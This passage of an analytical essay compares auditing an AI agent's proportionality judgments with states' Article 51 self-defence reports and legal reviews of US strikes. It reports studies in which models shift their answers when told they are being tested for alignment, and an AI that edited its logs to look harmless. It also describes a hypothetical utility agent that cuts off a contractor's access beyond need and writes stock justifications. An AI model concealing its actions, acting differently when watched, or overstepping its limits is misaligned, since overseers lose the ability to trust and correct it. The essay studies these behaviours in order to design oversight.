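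In the 76 scenarios about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The 43% figure is a little less alarming than it sounds, because a model that preferred one option 90% of the time would still give five matching answers in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The 24% figure is harder to excuse, because a government that asked only once would not know whether another run would have given the other kind of advice.

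The models' choices also varied by country. They chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. When models advised China, for instance, a quarter of the responses in a small follow-up mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Unlike a change of language, a change of country can change the facts. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices significantly for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

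A third study comes closest to measuring the weights in Alexy's formula. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. The chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and cost could each be low or high, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Comparing the answers across these combinations shows how much each factor affected them, whatever reasons a model might give.

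He then repeated everything with one extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in every model. The chance of success had counted most for 17 of the 20 models, but with the added sentence, civilian deaths counted most for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. An auditor who tells an agent that she is testing its values may therefore measure weights that it does not use at work.

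Models' judgments about ordinary rights show similar effects. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, translated 144 scenarios about governments restricting rights into seven other languages. On a five-point scale of approval, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. GPT-3.5 is very old, but the newer models in the study also tended to approve of the restrictions more in Hindi and Chinese than in English.

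### Models and the legal tests themselves

Models might do better when given a legal test to apply. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and three senior law students compared its reasoning with the judges'. The model nearly always went through the four steps of the court's test, even without being told to, but the students found its work weakest on the last step, which includes proportionality.

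In one case, a Turkish prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The judges accepted that messages could be hidden in large bundles of paper and that staff could not reasonably check them all. GPT-5.4 missed this point. It may have been at a disadvantage because it did not see the parties' arguments. Even so, a note with a tidy paragraph under each heading should not reassure an auditor. She also cannot safely leave the marking to other models, because the three AI judges in the study agreed with one another much more than with the students.

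Studies of humanitarian law have mostly measured how much harm models accept. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of simulated military decisions, disproportionate force made up 38% of the models' legal violations, more than any other kind. Models that identified the legal constraints in a scenario more often also complied more often, which suggests that many violations began when a model missed a hospital or a civilian area. In another simulation, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), the civilian harm that models tolerated depended mainly on which model was deciding, and the region of the conflict made little difference. Llama 3.1 accepted the most harm. Two armies with the same law and the same intelligence could therefore get different advice on what is excessive if they used different models.

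*Judge AI* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It reports a replication, with AI models, of an experiment in which judges decided which American state's law governed damages after a car accident. The researchers varied the applicable legal doctrine and how sympathetic the parties were. The models mostly responded to the doctrine and ignored the sympathy, as they should have. The 61 human judges in the original experiment had responded to neither. Models may therefore be fairly consistent when a rule settles the matter and less so when they have to weigh competing interests.

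### A consistency check

These experiments suggest a simple way to test a claim about proportionality, which is to describe the same facts in different words and check whether the verdict changes. If it does, the wording was one of the reasons for the verdict, and an honest account of the weighing must include it.

The engineer should also change facts that ought to matter, because an agent can pass the first half of the check by ignoring the facts altogether. GPT-5.2, for example, was very consistent across Touchent's four languages because it launched in at least 93% of runs whatever the situation. The engineer can use the weight formula to work out which way the verdict should move. The total cut-off should become less common if the evidence of an attack is weaker or if more monitoring would be lost, for instance at all twelve stations instead of two.

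Suppose she runs each version 50 times, with these invented results:

| What the agent reads at 02:10 | What should happen | Total cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| The original log and instructions | | 40 |
| The same log in Spanish | No real change | 37 |
| "Users" in place of "external parties" in the instructions | No real change | 14 |
| The original, with the technician's shift at the top of the log | Far fewer cut-offs | 39 |

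The difference between 40 and 37 could easily be chance, but the drop to 14 could not, so the agent was reacting to a phrase that makes the contractor's staff sound like strangers. The last row is stronger evidence against the note, because the agent had almost no evidence of an attack left and still behaved much as before. It does not seem to have weighed the threat and the harm, whatever it wrote about them.

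She has to choose the rewordings carefully, because changing a word can change the information the agent receives. If another security program labels the log-ins "attack", replacing the label with "unusual activity" removes that program's assessment, which the agent may be right to consider. Someone who does not know the results should confirm that each pair of versions states the same facts. She should also run some versions with a sentence announcing a test and some without, because one such sentence affected Chupilkin's models.

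When the evidence puts W at 1, the agent may reasonably choose either action, so mixed results, even a split of 25 to 25, break no rule of proportionality. The contractor could still fairly complain that its access depended on chance. If the utility has told the agent to take the smaller step in such a stalemate, the engineer can check that too, and she should find hardly any total cut-offs.

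## What states tell the Security Council when they claim self-defence

Since 1945, Article 51 of the UN Charter has required governments that use force in self-defence to report it, without being asked, to the Security Council, the UN body responsible for keeping the peace. The engineer, by contrast, has had to search for her agent's reasons. If regulators made AI agents report their drastic actions, Article 51 would be the closest precedent in international law, and it has been in force long enough to show how such a rule works in practice.

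### What the duty requires

Article 51 allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. It also requires that the measures the state takes be "immediately reported to the Security Council".

*The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* (Green, 2015) explains that the drafters of Article 51 wanted the new Security Council to control the use of force. They treated self-defence as a stopgap that let a victim fight until the Council took over. The report would alert the Council and help it judge whether the claim was genuine.

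The Council would need facts and arguments to judge a claim, but the Charter requires neither. An October 1944 draft on regional defence arrangements would have had the Council "at all times be kept fully informed", but the drafters dropped that phrase in 1945. According to van den Herik (2019), in *Article 51’s Reporting Requirement as a Space for Legal Argument and Factfulness*, the equally authoritative French, Russian and Spanish versions use words closer to "brought to the attention" or "communicated". So a bare notice may be enough.

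The Charter requires a state to report only the "measures taken". The state does not have to say which attack it was answering, why nothing milder would have worked or why the harm was proportionate, even though its action is lawful only if it answered an attack and was necessary and proportionate. By the standards of the courts that review officials, this is hardly a duty to give reasons.

The UN Charter does not prescribe a form for reporting self-defence to the Security Council. In 1958 Britain reported its intervention in Jordan orally, during a Council debate. In 2001 Poland first reported its part in the Afghan war in a few paragraphs of a 37-page document on counter-terrorism. Nearly every state now sends a letter to the Council's president or the UN Secretary-General.

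### What a missing report suggests

The United States sent no report when it claimed in the 1980s to be defending El Salvador against Nicaragua. In its 1986 judgment on the dispute, the International Court of Justice could not apply the Charter because of a condition the United States had attached to the court's jurisdiction. It applied customary law instead, which does not require a state to report. But the judges added that a missing report may help to show whether the state "was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence".

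The inference is sensible but weak. A government that believes it has been attacked usually wants the world to know. But Judge Schwebel objected in his dissent that an aggressor could then act covertly while its victim could not, which he called "a bizarre result". States also sometimes stay silent for diplomatic reasons. Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* notes that India sent the Council no formal communication about its strikes in Pakistan in May 2025, although its officials used the language of self-defence.

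Most legal writers agree that failing to report does not make a lawful defence unlawful. Otherwise an aggressor would benefit from its victim's failure to report. Reporting does not make an unlawful attack lawful either. Russia, for example, reported its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 in a two-paragraph letter with a speech by President Putin attached.

An auditor could draw a similar inference about an AI agent, but should do so more carefully. If the utility's agent had reported its last forty cut-offs but not this one, the engineer would want to know why, and she should check whether the message failed to send before suspecting the agent. Active concealment is much stronger evidence, as when Claude Mythos 5, in the UK AI Security Institute's test, edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

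### Two hundred reports

Green and a research assistant, Bethany Lucas, looked for every report that states submitted from 1998 to 2013, and found 200. Iraq sent 106 of them. In 103 of these, written between January 1999 and May 2002, it objected in nearly identical terms to American and British aircraft in its airspace. Excluding those 103 leaves 97 reports.

Because reports have no fixed form, the search may have missed some. The number that states should have filed is even harder to know, since nobody keeps a list of self-defence claims. Green made a rough estimate from Uppsala University's database of armed conflicts. He removed purely internal conflicts and uses of force that the Council had authorised, and assumed that states had justified the rest as self-defence. A check of one case in ten supported the assumption. He estimated 141 claims in this way and concluded that states now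 report most of their actions.

The figures give that conclusion less support than they appear to. Many of the 97 reports are repeats. Green estimates that states made only six claims in 2001, but 19 reports date from that year because each member of the coalition in Afghanistan wrote its own letter. For 2011 and 2012, he estimates 21 claims but found no reports.

States that do report are fairly prompt. Of 56 reports sent after a state had used force, 31 arrived within about a week. But the reports tend to contain little detail. Only 26 per cent ran to three pages or more, and the longest had 13. Most of the detail is about the enemy's conduct. Eritrea sent 11 pages about its conflict with Ethiopia in 1998 and gave only one line to its own military response.

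Self-defence must be proportionate to be lawful, but only three of the 200 reports mentioned proportionality. Only one of those, from Iran in 2001, made a real attempt to show that the response had been proportionate. Leaving out Iraq's letters, none of which mentioned proportionality, raises the share only to about 3 per cent.

States sent another 41 reports before using any force. Two described a particular response, such as Lebanon's 2003 announcement that it would fire anti-aircraft guns at Israeli aircraft in its airspace. The other 39 merely reserved a right to act in self-defence at some point, which makes them closer to threats than to reports. In January 2013, for example, North Korea used such a letter to promise a stronger nuclear deterrent.

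*Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) catalogues states' apparent self-defence reports to the Security Council from October 1945 to the end of 2018. Researchers can search the catalogue by country, date and whether the alleged attacker was a state or an armed group, and compare a government's latest claim with its earlier ones.

The number of claims seems to be rising. The Permanent Mission of Mexico to the United Nations, in *Mexico’s position paper on the interpretation and application of Article 51* (2025), counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021. That is nearly 20 a year, compared with about six reports a year in the period Green studied. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, and Mexico has long campaigned against broad readings of self-defence, but differences in counting probably cannot explain a threefold rise.

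### The Council as a filing office

No formal decision of the Council from 1998 to 2013 cited a self-defence report. Green found 139 decisions that dealt with the same events as a report, roughly 5 per cent of the Council's output, but could not tell whether the reports had influenced any of them. He found no Council member who referred to a report in an open meeting during those years, and no state that used its report to ask for a place on the Council's agenda.

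Sievers and Daws (2019, *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council*) confirm that the Council still has no set practice for reviewing reports. They quote a Mexican diplomat who did not know whether the Council did anything with them "beyond acting as a filing office". The Permanent Mission of Mexico to the United Nations lists 22 reports from 2020 to 2023 that the Council never discussed at a meeting. Members' legal advisers usually discuss the issues informally, but nothing obliges the Council to go further.

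The Council has political reasons for this. To rule on a report, its members would have to decide who started the fighting, and any of the five permanent members can veto a decision.

Green suspects that states write short reports because nobody uses them, and that nobody uses them because they are short. He also accepts that governments can have good reasons to say little, since a detailed report could reveal military plans to the enemy and a public accusation could wreck negotiations. Cambodia and Thailand wrote relatively full reports on their border clashes of October 2008, but only after the fighting had stopped.

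Secrecy is a poor reason to leave proportionality out of a letter. A government has good reason to keep its next target secret, but it can describe its aim and the general scale of its operation without helping anyone shoot down its aircraft. Some letters are vague even about past events. In July 2019 an American warship brought down Iranian drones near the Strait of Hormuz. Two weeks later, the United States reported that it had taken "necessary and proportionate" action, which destroyed "one or more" of them.

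### Four governments and one campaign

The letters about ISIL, the armed group that seized much of Iraq and Syria, are useful to compare because they concern largely the same facts. From 2014, several governments attacked the group in Syria after Iraq asked for help. Just Security compares what four of these governments told the Council.

The United States wrote first, on 23 September 2014. It described Iraq's request and the threat from ISIL, and argued that a state may attack an armed group in another country if that country's government is unwilling or unable to stop it. It described its own actions in general terms and called them necessary and proportionate. Canada also gave some detail and made the same legal argument. Britain and France mentioned Iraq's request and their own actions in Syria, but little else.

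In its letter, France did not say whether it accepted the American theory, which is the most disputed part of the case. Many other governments sent no letter. By late 2019, only 11 of the coalition's 75 listed partners had sent one citing Article 51, though some of the others may never have used force.

*El deber de comunicar al Consejo de Seguridad* (Obregón Fernández, 2025), a Spanish-language study of recent letters, finds that states commonly give a reason for invoking self-defence, cite Article 51 and add that their measures are "necessary and proportionate". The United States, Turkey, Britain, Denmark, Norway and Belgium all used that formula about Syria.

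He also found better letters, sent by the United States between 2021 and 2024 to report several strikes in Syria on groups it linked to Iran. It described the targets each time, explained that it wanted to deter further attacks and calm the situation, and in some letters stated that non-military measures had proved inadequate. These letters show that the United States can report more fully than it did about Iran in 2026.

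### The letter of 10 March 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran. Ten days later the American ambassador, Michael Waltz, reported the campaign to the Council in a letter of less than two pages (US Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, 2026). The table lists the letter's claims alongside the support given for them.

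| Point | What the United States asserts | Support in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Measures taken | Combat operations alongside Israel since 28 February | The start date and some broad aims, but no targets |
| Armed attack | Iran and groups it backs have attacked Americans and Israel for decades | Incidents since 1979, including over 100 attacks on American personnel and facilities in Syria and Iraq from 2021 to 2024 |
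| Imminence | Any analysis of imminence must consider Iran's past conduct and the danger of its having nuclear weapons and missiles | The same history, and a claim that Iran had greatly expanded missile production, without figures |
| Exhausted alternatives | Iran refused to negotiate in good faith after June 2025 | No dates, offers or mediators |
| Necessity | The actions are "necessary" | The claim about negotiations |
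| Proportionality | The actions are "proportionate" | None |

The United States says what an analysis of imminence should consider but never says that an Iranian attack was imminent, leaving the reader to draw that conclusion.

Some of the letter's evidence of an armed attack may postdate the start of the campaign it is meant to justify. Besides the older incidents, the letter mentions "ongoing" missile and drone attacks on civilians across the Middle East, with no dates. By 10 March, Iran was already striking back. Anything it launched after 28 February cannot have been a reason for starting the campaign on that day, and the letter does not separate those attacks from earlier ones. Under the record rule, an American court reviewing an agency's decision would require that separation.

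Readers cannot check proportionality from the letter alone. Its stated aims are to protect American forces, allies and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In April the State Department gave a different list that included destroying Iran's navy and its missile industry. Readers could not have guessed from the letter how large an operation the word "proportionate" was meant to cover.

### The letter of June 2025

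The same mission had done somewhat better nine months earlier, after American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In its letter of 27 June, the US Mission to the United Nations (2025) gave the date of the strike (22 June), the three targets (Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan) and the objective of destroying Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. It cited the hundreds of ballistic missiles launched at Israel in 2024 and identified an obstacle in the negotiations, Iran's refusal to stop enriching uranium beyond the level needed for civilian power.

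The most useful statement in the earlier US letter was that the action was "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear program". A critic could test that claim, because a single American bomb on a naval base that day would have refuted it. The letter of March 2026 contains no comparable statement.

The wording is otherwise very similar. In both letters the United States calls its conduct necessary and proportionate, states that peaceful measures were exhausted, accuses Iran of having "refused to negotiate in good faith" and says it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to trust Iran. Some of this repetition is innocent, because government lawyers reuse old phrases to avoid implying a change of position. But one letter covered a strike on three sites on a single day, and the other covered an open-ended campaign. If the engineer changed the facts given to her agent that much and got the same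 sentence about proportionality, she would conclude that she could learn nothing about the facts from that sentence.

### Whether the war had already started

Brian Finucane, who has helped draft such letters for the American government, argues in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the March letter identifies no armed attack by Iran that could justify the campaign. Attacks by Hamas or the Houthis count as Iran's only if they are attributable to Iran under international law, and the letter does not explain how they would be. Any right to respond to the hostage-taking of 1979 expired long ago, and the United States did not rely on the hostage-taking even when it fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988.

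On imminence, he quotes the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, who resigned on 17 March and wrote that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation". On alternatives, he points out that Omani mediators had expected technical talks to continue the following week. This weakens the claim that diplomacy was exhausted but does not disprove it, because a state need not continue pointless talks, and planned talks may still be pointless. The United States did not explain why further talks would have been pointless, as it needed to do to support the claim.

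The fullest defence came on 21 April from Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser. ThePrint reported that the department posted his statement on its website without sending it to the media, as it does with most statements. The Jerusalem Post noted that it appeared days before a 1 May deadline for the administration to get Congress's approval or move to end the war. In the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), Rubinstein argues as follows:

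1. Iran's attacks, made directly and through armed groups, had put it in an armed conflict with Israel and the United States by June 2025 at the latest.
2. A conflict ends only when the fighting has stopped so firmly that it is unlikely to resume. The ceasefire of June 2025 was only a pause, during which every side planned for more fighting.
3. The attacks of February 2026 therefore continued an existing conflict, and a state in an ongoing conflict has no duty "to continually reassess" necessity and proportionality.
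4. Even if it had such a duty, the campaign would pass, because proportionality depends on the whole series of attacks and on how much force would deter more of them.

He adds that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

The third step has some merit. A country fighting off an invasion does not have to prove before every shot that another attack is coming. Scholars disagree about how far this goes. Van den Herik cites Judith Gardam, who thinks a state must keep assessing the proportionality of its self-defence throughout the fighting, and Yoram Dinstein, who disputes this.

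But Finucane shows in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* that the source Rubinstein cites does not support his claim. The source is a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser. Egan said that a state which has "lawfully resorted to force" against an armed group need not reassess before each later action whether an attack is imminent. Rubinstein applies this statement about imminence to necessity and proportionality. According to an American policy document from the same year, both requirements still limit the use of force in an ongoing conflict when that force could affect other states' rights.

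Egan's sentence also assumes the state was entitled to start fighting. Rubinstein's argument requires an armed attack at the beginning of the conflict, and he gives several possible start dates. Iran fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, but Finucane notes that both barrages followed Israeli attacks, including a deadly strike on an Iranian government building in Damascus.

The second step conflicts with the administration's earlier statements. In June 2025 President Trump announced the war's "Official END", and that October the State Department listed Israel and Iran among eight wars he had ended. Critics had also treated the new letter to the Council as proof of a new war. Rubinstein fairly replies that the United States often sends such letters during a conflict already under way.

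Finucane's main argument is stronger than Rubinstein's. Rubinstein takes his test for when a conflict ends from the law on how armies must fight, and the capture of a single soldier can be enough to trigger that law. Such a low threshold makes sense for protecting the prisoner, but it would be absurd if the same capture also freed a government from having to show that a bombing campaign was necessary. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, and that did not excuse the invasion of 2022. A pause of eight months also gives a government time to try something other than force, and the test of necessity is about whether such alternatives were available.

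The fourth step is more serious, because a long series of attacks may justify a larger response than the latest attack alone would. To use that argument, the United States would have to identify the attacks that were still continuing. According to Just Security, Rubinstein names no Iranian attack on either country between the ceasefire and 28 February.

He also argues that the last real chance to stop a nuclear attack may come before the attacker has a weapon. That fear is reasonable, but the United States rejected similar reasoning in 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor. It told the Council that a state's capacity to destroy another was not a sufficient basis for defensive force.

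The March letter had already mentioned an ongoing conflict, so an American court would probably accept that part of the April statement as a fuller explanation of the original reasons, which the Supreme Court allowed in the DACA case. The claim that necessity need not be reassessed, however, was new. The letter's longest paragraph discussed what an analysis of imminence should include, but six weeks later, after critics had spent that time refuting imminence, the government declined to rely on it.

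Rubinstein's statement to foreign critics that the conflict had been running since June 2025 also creates a problem under American law. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised. Finucane points out that if the conflict had been running since June, the 60 days had run out long before the bombing in February. An auditor can likewise compare the explanations that anyone gives to different readers for the same action.

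### Why a poor report is better than none

Green ends his study by asking whether a "cloud of paperwork" that everyone ignores is any better than no paperwork. Van den Herik is more hopeful. She builds on the legal scholar Thomas Franck's idea that a vague standard such as proportionality becomes clearer when a respected institution gives a "second opinion" on how a party has applied it. International courts rarely give one because few cases about the use of force reach them. She would therefore strengthen reporting to the Council and extend it to any use of force, including military help that a government has invited.

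Some evidence supports her view. In the oil platforms case, the International Court of Justice quoted the letters the United States had sent to the Council in 1987 and 1988 to establish what it had claimed, although the Court also had the government's lengthy pleadings. When Turkey reported operations in Syria and Iraq, both governments protested in writing. Sievers and Daws describe a Syrian letter of February 2018, which argued that only an attack by another state, not one by terrorists, gives rise to a right of self-defence. Turkey continued its operations, but each side had committed itself to a position that others could quote later. Finucane likewise needed the public March letter to show that the American case had shifted between March and April.

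Reporting a self-defence claim works only if the states that might object know the report exists. The Permanent Mission of Mexico to the United Nations complains that the UN does not circulate these reports to all member states and that small delegations lack the staff to search for them. Sharing them matters because governments can change international law by acting in a new way while others accept it. Mexico argues that a state's silence about a report it never saw does not count as acceptance.

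### Proposals for minimum content

Obregón Fernández would require every report to cite Article 51, identify the attacker and describe the attack. The description would cover where and when the attack happened, the victims and damage, and why it was grave enough to count as an armed attack. A state that acted before being attacked would also have to explain why it thought an attack was imminent. He would have states address the legal conditions for using force, including necessity and proportionality. Brazil has similarly asked for enough information about the attack to let others judge the response.

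The organisation Security Council Report, writing in Just Security, suggests that a working group of the Council draft guidelines on what states' reports should contain, when states should send them and how the Council should respond. It also proposes a public database of these reports, updated as new ones arrive, and public briefings by the states that send them.

These changes would need political agreement but not an amendment to the Charter. Obregón Fernández regards the Council's inaction as the main obstacle. Mexico has tried since 2018 to have a UN committee discuss Article 51, but a few states have been able to block it because the committee works by consensus. A water utility could decide immediately what its agent must report, without needing this kind of agreement.

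### A report from the utility's agent

Suppose the utility's only reporting rule is that its agent must tell the operations manager about every cut-off immediately. After a year the manager has received sixty notes and no longer reads them, because in each one the agent states that an attack was imminent, that nothing else would have worked and that the harm was small.

Stock phrases are a greater risk here than at the UN, where a government's lawyers have to agree on a letter and an ambassador has to sign it. The utility should ask for particular facts and take as many of them as possible from systems the agent cannot alter. Asking for longer notes would not help, because the model can write five pages almost as easily as one line.

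| Part of the report | Source | Entry for 02:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures taken | The access system's log | All of the contractor's accounts closed from 02:10 to 07:10 |
| Evidence of an attack | The log-in server's log | Three log-ins to one account from an unfamiliar device, and no commands to any pump |
| Who was behind it | The agent | Unknown |
| Milder options | The agent, from a fixed list | A separate reason for rejecting each one |
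| Expected harm | The agent, before acting | Monitoring lost at two stations, with an estimate of how long the tanks would last |
| Next review | The agent | The time at which it will reconsider |

The last line deals with the utility's version of the ongoing-conflict argument, in which the agent could declare an incident, treat every later cut-off as part of it, and never explain itself again. Some lawyers argue that a state must report again when the material facts change, such as when it extends its operations to another country. The utility could require a new report whenever the agent cuts off someone else, and whenever access is still closed after the review time. If the agent had set the review at 02:10 for 02:20, when the engineer would have answered her phone, it would have had to justify the rest of the cut-off separately.

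The agent could still invent plausible entries for its own lines, so the engineer would need to re-run it now and then. But the form makes omissions much easier to notice, since a blank beside "suspend the one account" stands out more than a sentence missing from a fluent paragraph.

The utility should also send the report to the contractor and invite a reply. If an intruder might be reading the contractor's email, the utility can telephone instead. It can give the account and times of the log-ins without revealing how it detected them. Syria could not stop Turkey by writing to the Council, but the contractor's night supervisor could have ended this incident by explaining that the technician on shift had a new phone.

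## Legal review before the action

A government usually writes to the Security Council after it has used force. For some actions, officials must consult a lawyer beforehand, when an objection could still prevent the harm. The utility's agent cut off the contractor at 02:10 without asking anyone, and the utility could similarly require it to consult someone before taking such an action.

### Three procedures

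The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), part of the US Justice Department, tells the rest of the executive branch what the law allows. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, the executive branch considers this advice binding, and often asks for it in writing when a president uses force without authorisation from Congress. Officials also want an opinion for their own protection. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* explains that the Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute people who relied on its advice, so every White House acting close to a criminal prohibition has preferred to have its support. A president can still overrule OLC, as President Obama did in 2011 when he continued military action in Libya beyond 60 days. He sided with the State Department and his own White House lawyers,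 who thought it lawful.

Weapons reviews come much earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty, which also contains the wartime proportionality rule, leaves the procedure to each state and does not require states to publish the result. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

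Article 82 of the same treaty requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders. Before a planned strike, intelligence staff typically describe the target, its use and its surroundings, and estimate how many civilians the strike might kill. A lawyer then checks the target, the expected harm and the planned precautions against humanitarian law.

| | OLC opinion | Article 36 review | Advice on a strike |
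|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The White House or a department | Usually the body developing or buying the weapon | The commander or targeting staff |
| Facts the lawyer receives | Whatever the requester presents | Design, test results and intended use | The intelligence file and the casualty estimate |
| What the lawyer can block | In practice, an action that officials will not risk without approval | The weapon or some of its uses, if national rules allow | Usually nothing, because the commander decides |
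| What someone writes down | An opinion, often secret | A report, seldom published | A target file, or perhaps only a log entry if the strike is urgent |

In each procedure, the lawyer depends on facts from the people who want to act. Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* notes that OLC answers only the questions the White House chooses to ask, based on the facts the White House chooses to present.

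### The interrogation opinions

In August 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. In a companion opinion, OLC interpreted the criminal ban on torture as covering physical pain only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. The lawyers wrote that their facts about the prisoner came from the CIA and that their advice might not hold if those facts changed. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given the Justice Department inaccurate information about its interrogation programme.

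Jack Goldsmith took over OLC in 2003 and withdrew the companion opinion the next year. Deeks's *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) quotes his complaint about its "unusual lack of care and sobriety". Because his predecessors had written down their reasoning, he could find its faults and reject it. But officials had already relied on the opinion for almost two years. The review delayed the programme and embarrassed the people running it, but OLC approved waterboarding again in 2005 with new reasoning.

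### Boats and Venezuela

In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats that the government accused of carrying drugs. Senior military and civilian lawyers had questioned whether the proposed strikes were legal. The Intercept (2025) reported that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then wrote a classified opinion intended to protect everyone in the chain of command from prosecution. WOLA, a human rights group, dates the opinion to 5 September, three days after the first strike. Officials may have had a draft or spoken advice before then, but the opinion's date alone does not establish that review came first.

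By October 2025, Congress had repeatedly asked for the opinion without getting it, according to KVIA. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo* reports that a court has since heard arguments over its release. The opinion's main premise is nevertheless known to be that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would let it kill people it would otherwise have to arrest. OLC's answer therefore depended on a premise that came largely from its client. The *New York Times*, quoted by Goddard (2025) in *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump's Claims*, reported that the premise "derives heavily from assertions that the White House itself has put forward".

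The government was more open about Venezuela. American forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and ten days later the Justice Department released a redacted legal opinion on the operation (Pompilio, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*). OLC wrote the 22-page opinion, *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025), for the National Security Council's legal adviser and dated it 23 December, according to Newsday. It relied on facts from a briefing the day before, KEYT reports. The lawyers also adopted the analysis in their earlier opinions on the cartels and assumed that the reader knew the "underlying factual bases". Any factual mistake in those opinions could have carried over into this one.

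OLC openly acknowledged gaps in its evidence. Just Security points out that the lawyers had received no intelligence that weapons in Venezuela would imminently be used against the United States. Military commanders had not told them that Maduro's actions were a direct or imminent threat to American forces, and intelligence agencies had struggled to confirm that he personally directed drug trafficking. OLC still did not object. It wrote that the president "likely could conclude" that the operation was not a war in the constitutional sense, which would have required Congress's approval. In earlier opinions, OLC had made that finding itself instead of leaving it to the president.

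OLC's use of precedent was weaker still. It had approved sending troops to Haiti in 1994 partly because no bombardment would come first, and bombing Libya in 2011 partly because no ground invasion would follow. Neither reason applied to the Venezuela operation, which combined bombing with ground troops, but a reviewer who looked only for similarities with the earlier operations would miss this.

One possible sign of restraint is that American forces captured Maduro alive after OLC advised that, outside the law of armed conflict, the United States "probably could not target him directly for a lethal strike". But they had planned a capture anyway, so the advice may have changed nothing.

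### What secret reasons can still do

Deeks makes the best case for this kind of review. She accepts that public reasons are almost always better than secret ones, but she compares secret reasons with no reasons. She argues that an official who must write reasons has to slow down and gather information, and that colleagues in other agencies may then challenge the official's reasons. Written reasons also make it harder to act inconsistently later. If a general releases one detainee for a stated reason, officials who read it will expect the same treatment for a similar detainee and ask questions if they don't see it.

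A written reason may also become public. In 2013 President Obama approved top-secret rules for strikes on terrorist suspects outside war zones. Staff who proposed killing someone other than an identified high-value target had to explain why this was necessary for American policy. The government released the rules after the American Civil Liberties Union requested them. Officials who expect their reasons to become public have some motive to write ones they could defend.

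Deeks concedes that the discipline of giving reasons is weak when readers share the writer's views or have no power to object. An official can also give a credible reason that is not her actual one, or merely cite a category, such as "section 1.4(b)" when classifying a document.

Deeks relies mostly on examples and plausible incentives, which do not establish how often review stops anything. The public record probably overrepresents failures, because an operation that a lawyer quietly stopped leaves little to report. The boat strikes are still evidence against relying on a closed audience alone. According to a nominee for Army general counsel, lawyers across the national security agencies had contributed to that opinion. Some lawyers had raised doubts, but the strikes went ahead.

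### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, gives an estimate of 120 children killed.

The school had once been part of a naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images showed a wall between the two from 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault and suggested that the military may have used outdated targeting data.

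Suppose a lawyer received a file that described the school as part of a naval base, with few civilians nearby. She could apply the law perfectly and still approve the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers with the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite images with earlier ones. The lawyer might have caught the error by asking for the date of the latest image.

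Some people did have reason to doubt the data. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the military's systems were not connected and targeting staff missed the note. Cohen's sources said senior commanders had also bypassed database warnings, for "expediency", that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) adds that these warnings were built into the platform staff used to develop targets.

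An independent officer submitted findings in April, but the military command responsible for the war kept them. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official told Cohen that the officer's inquiry was meant to replace that review. The findings were still unpublished in late November, so outsiders cannot check whether a lawyer reviewed this target, what the file contained or whether anyone told the lawyer about the warnings.

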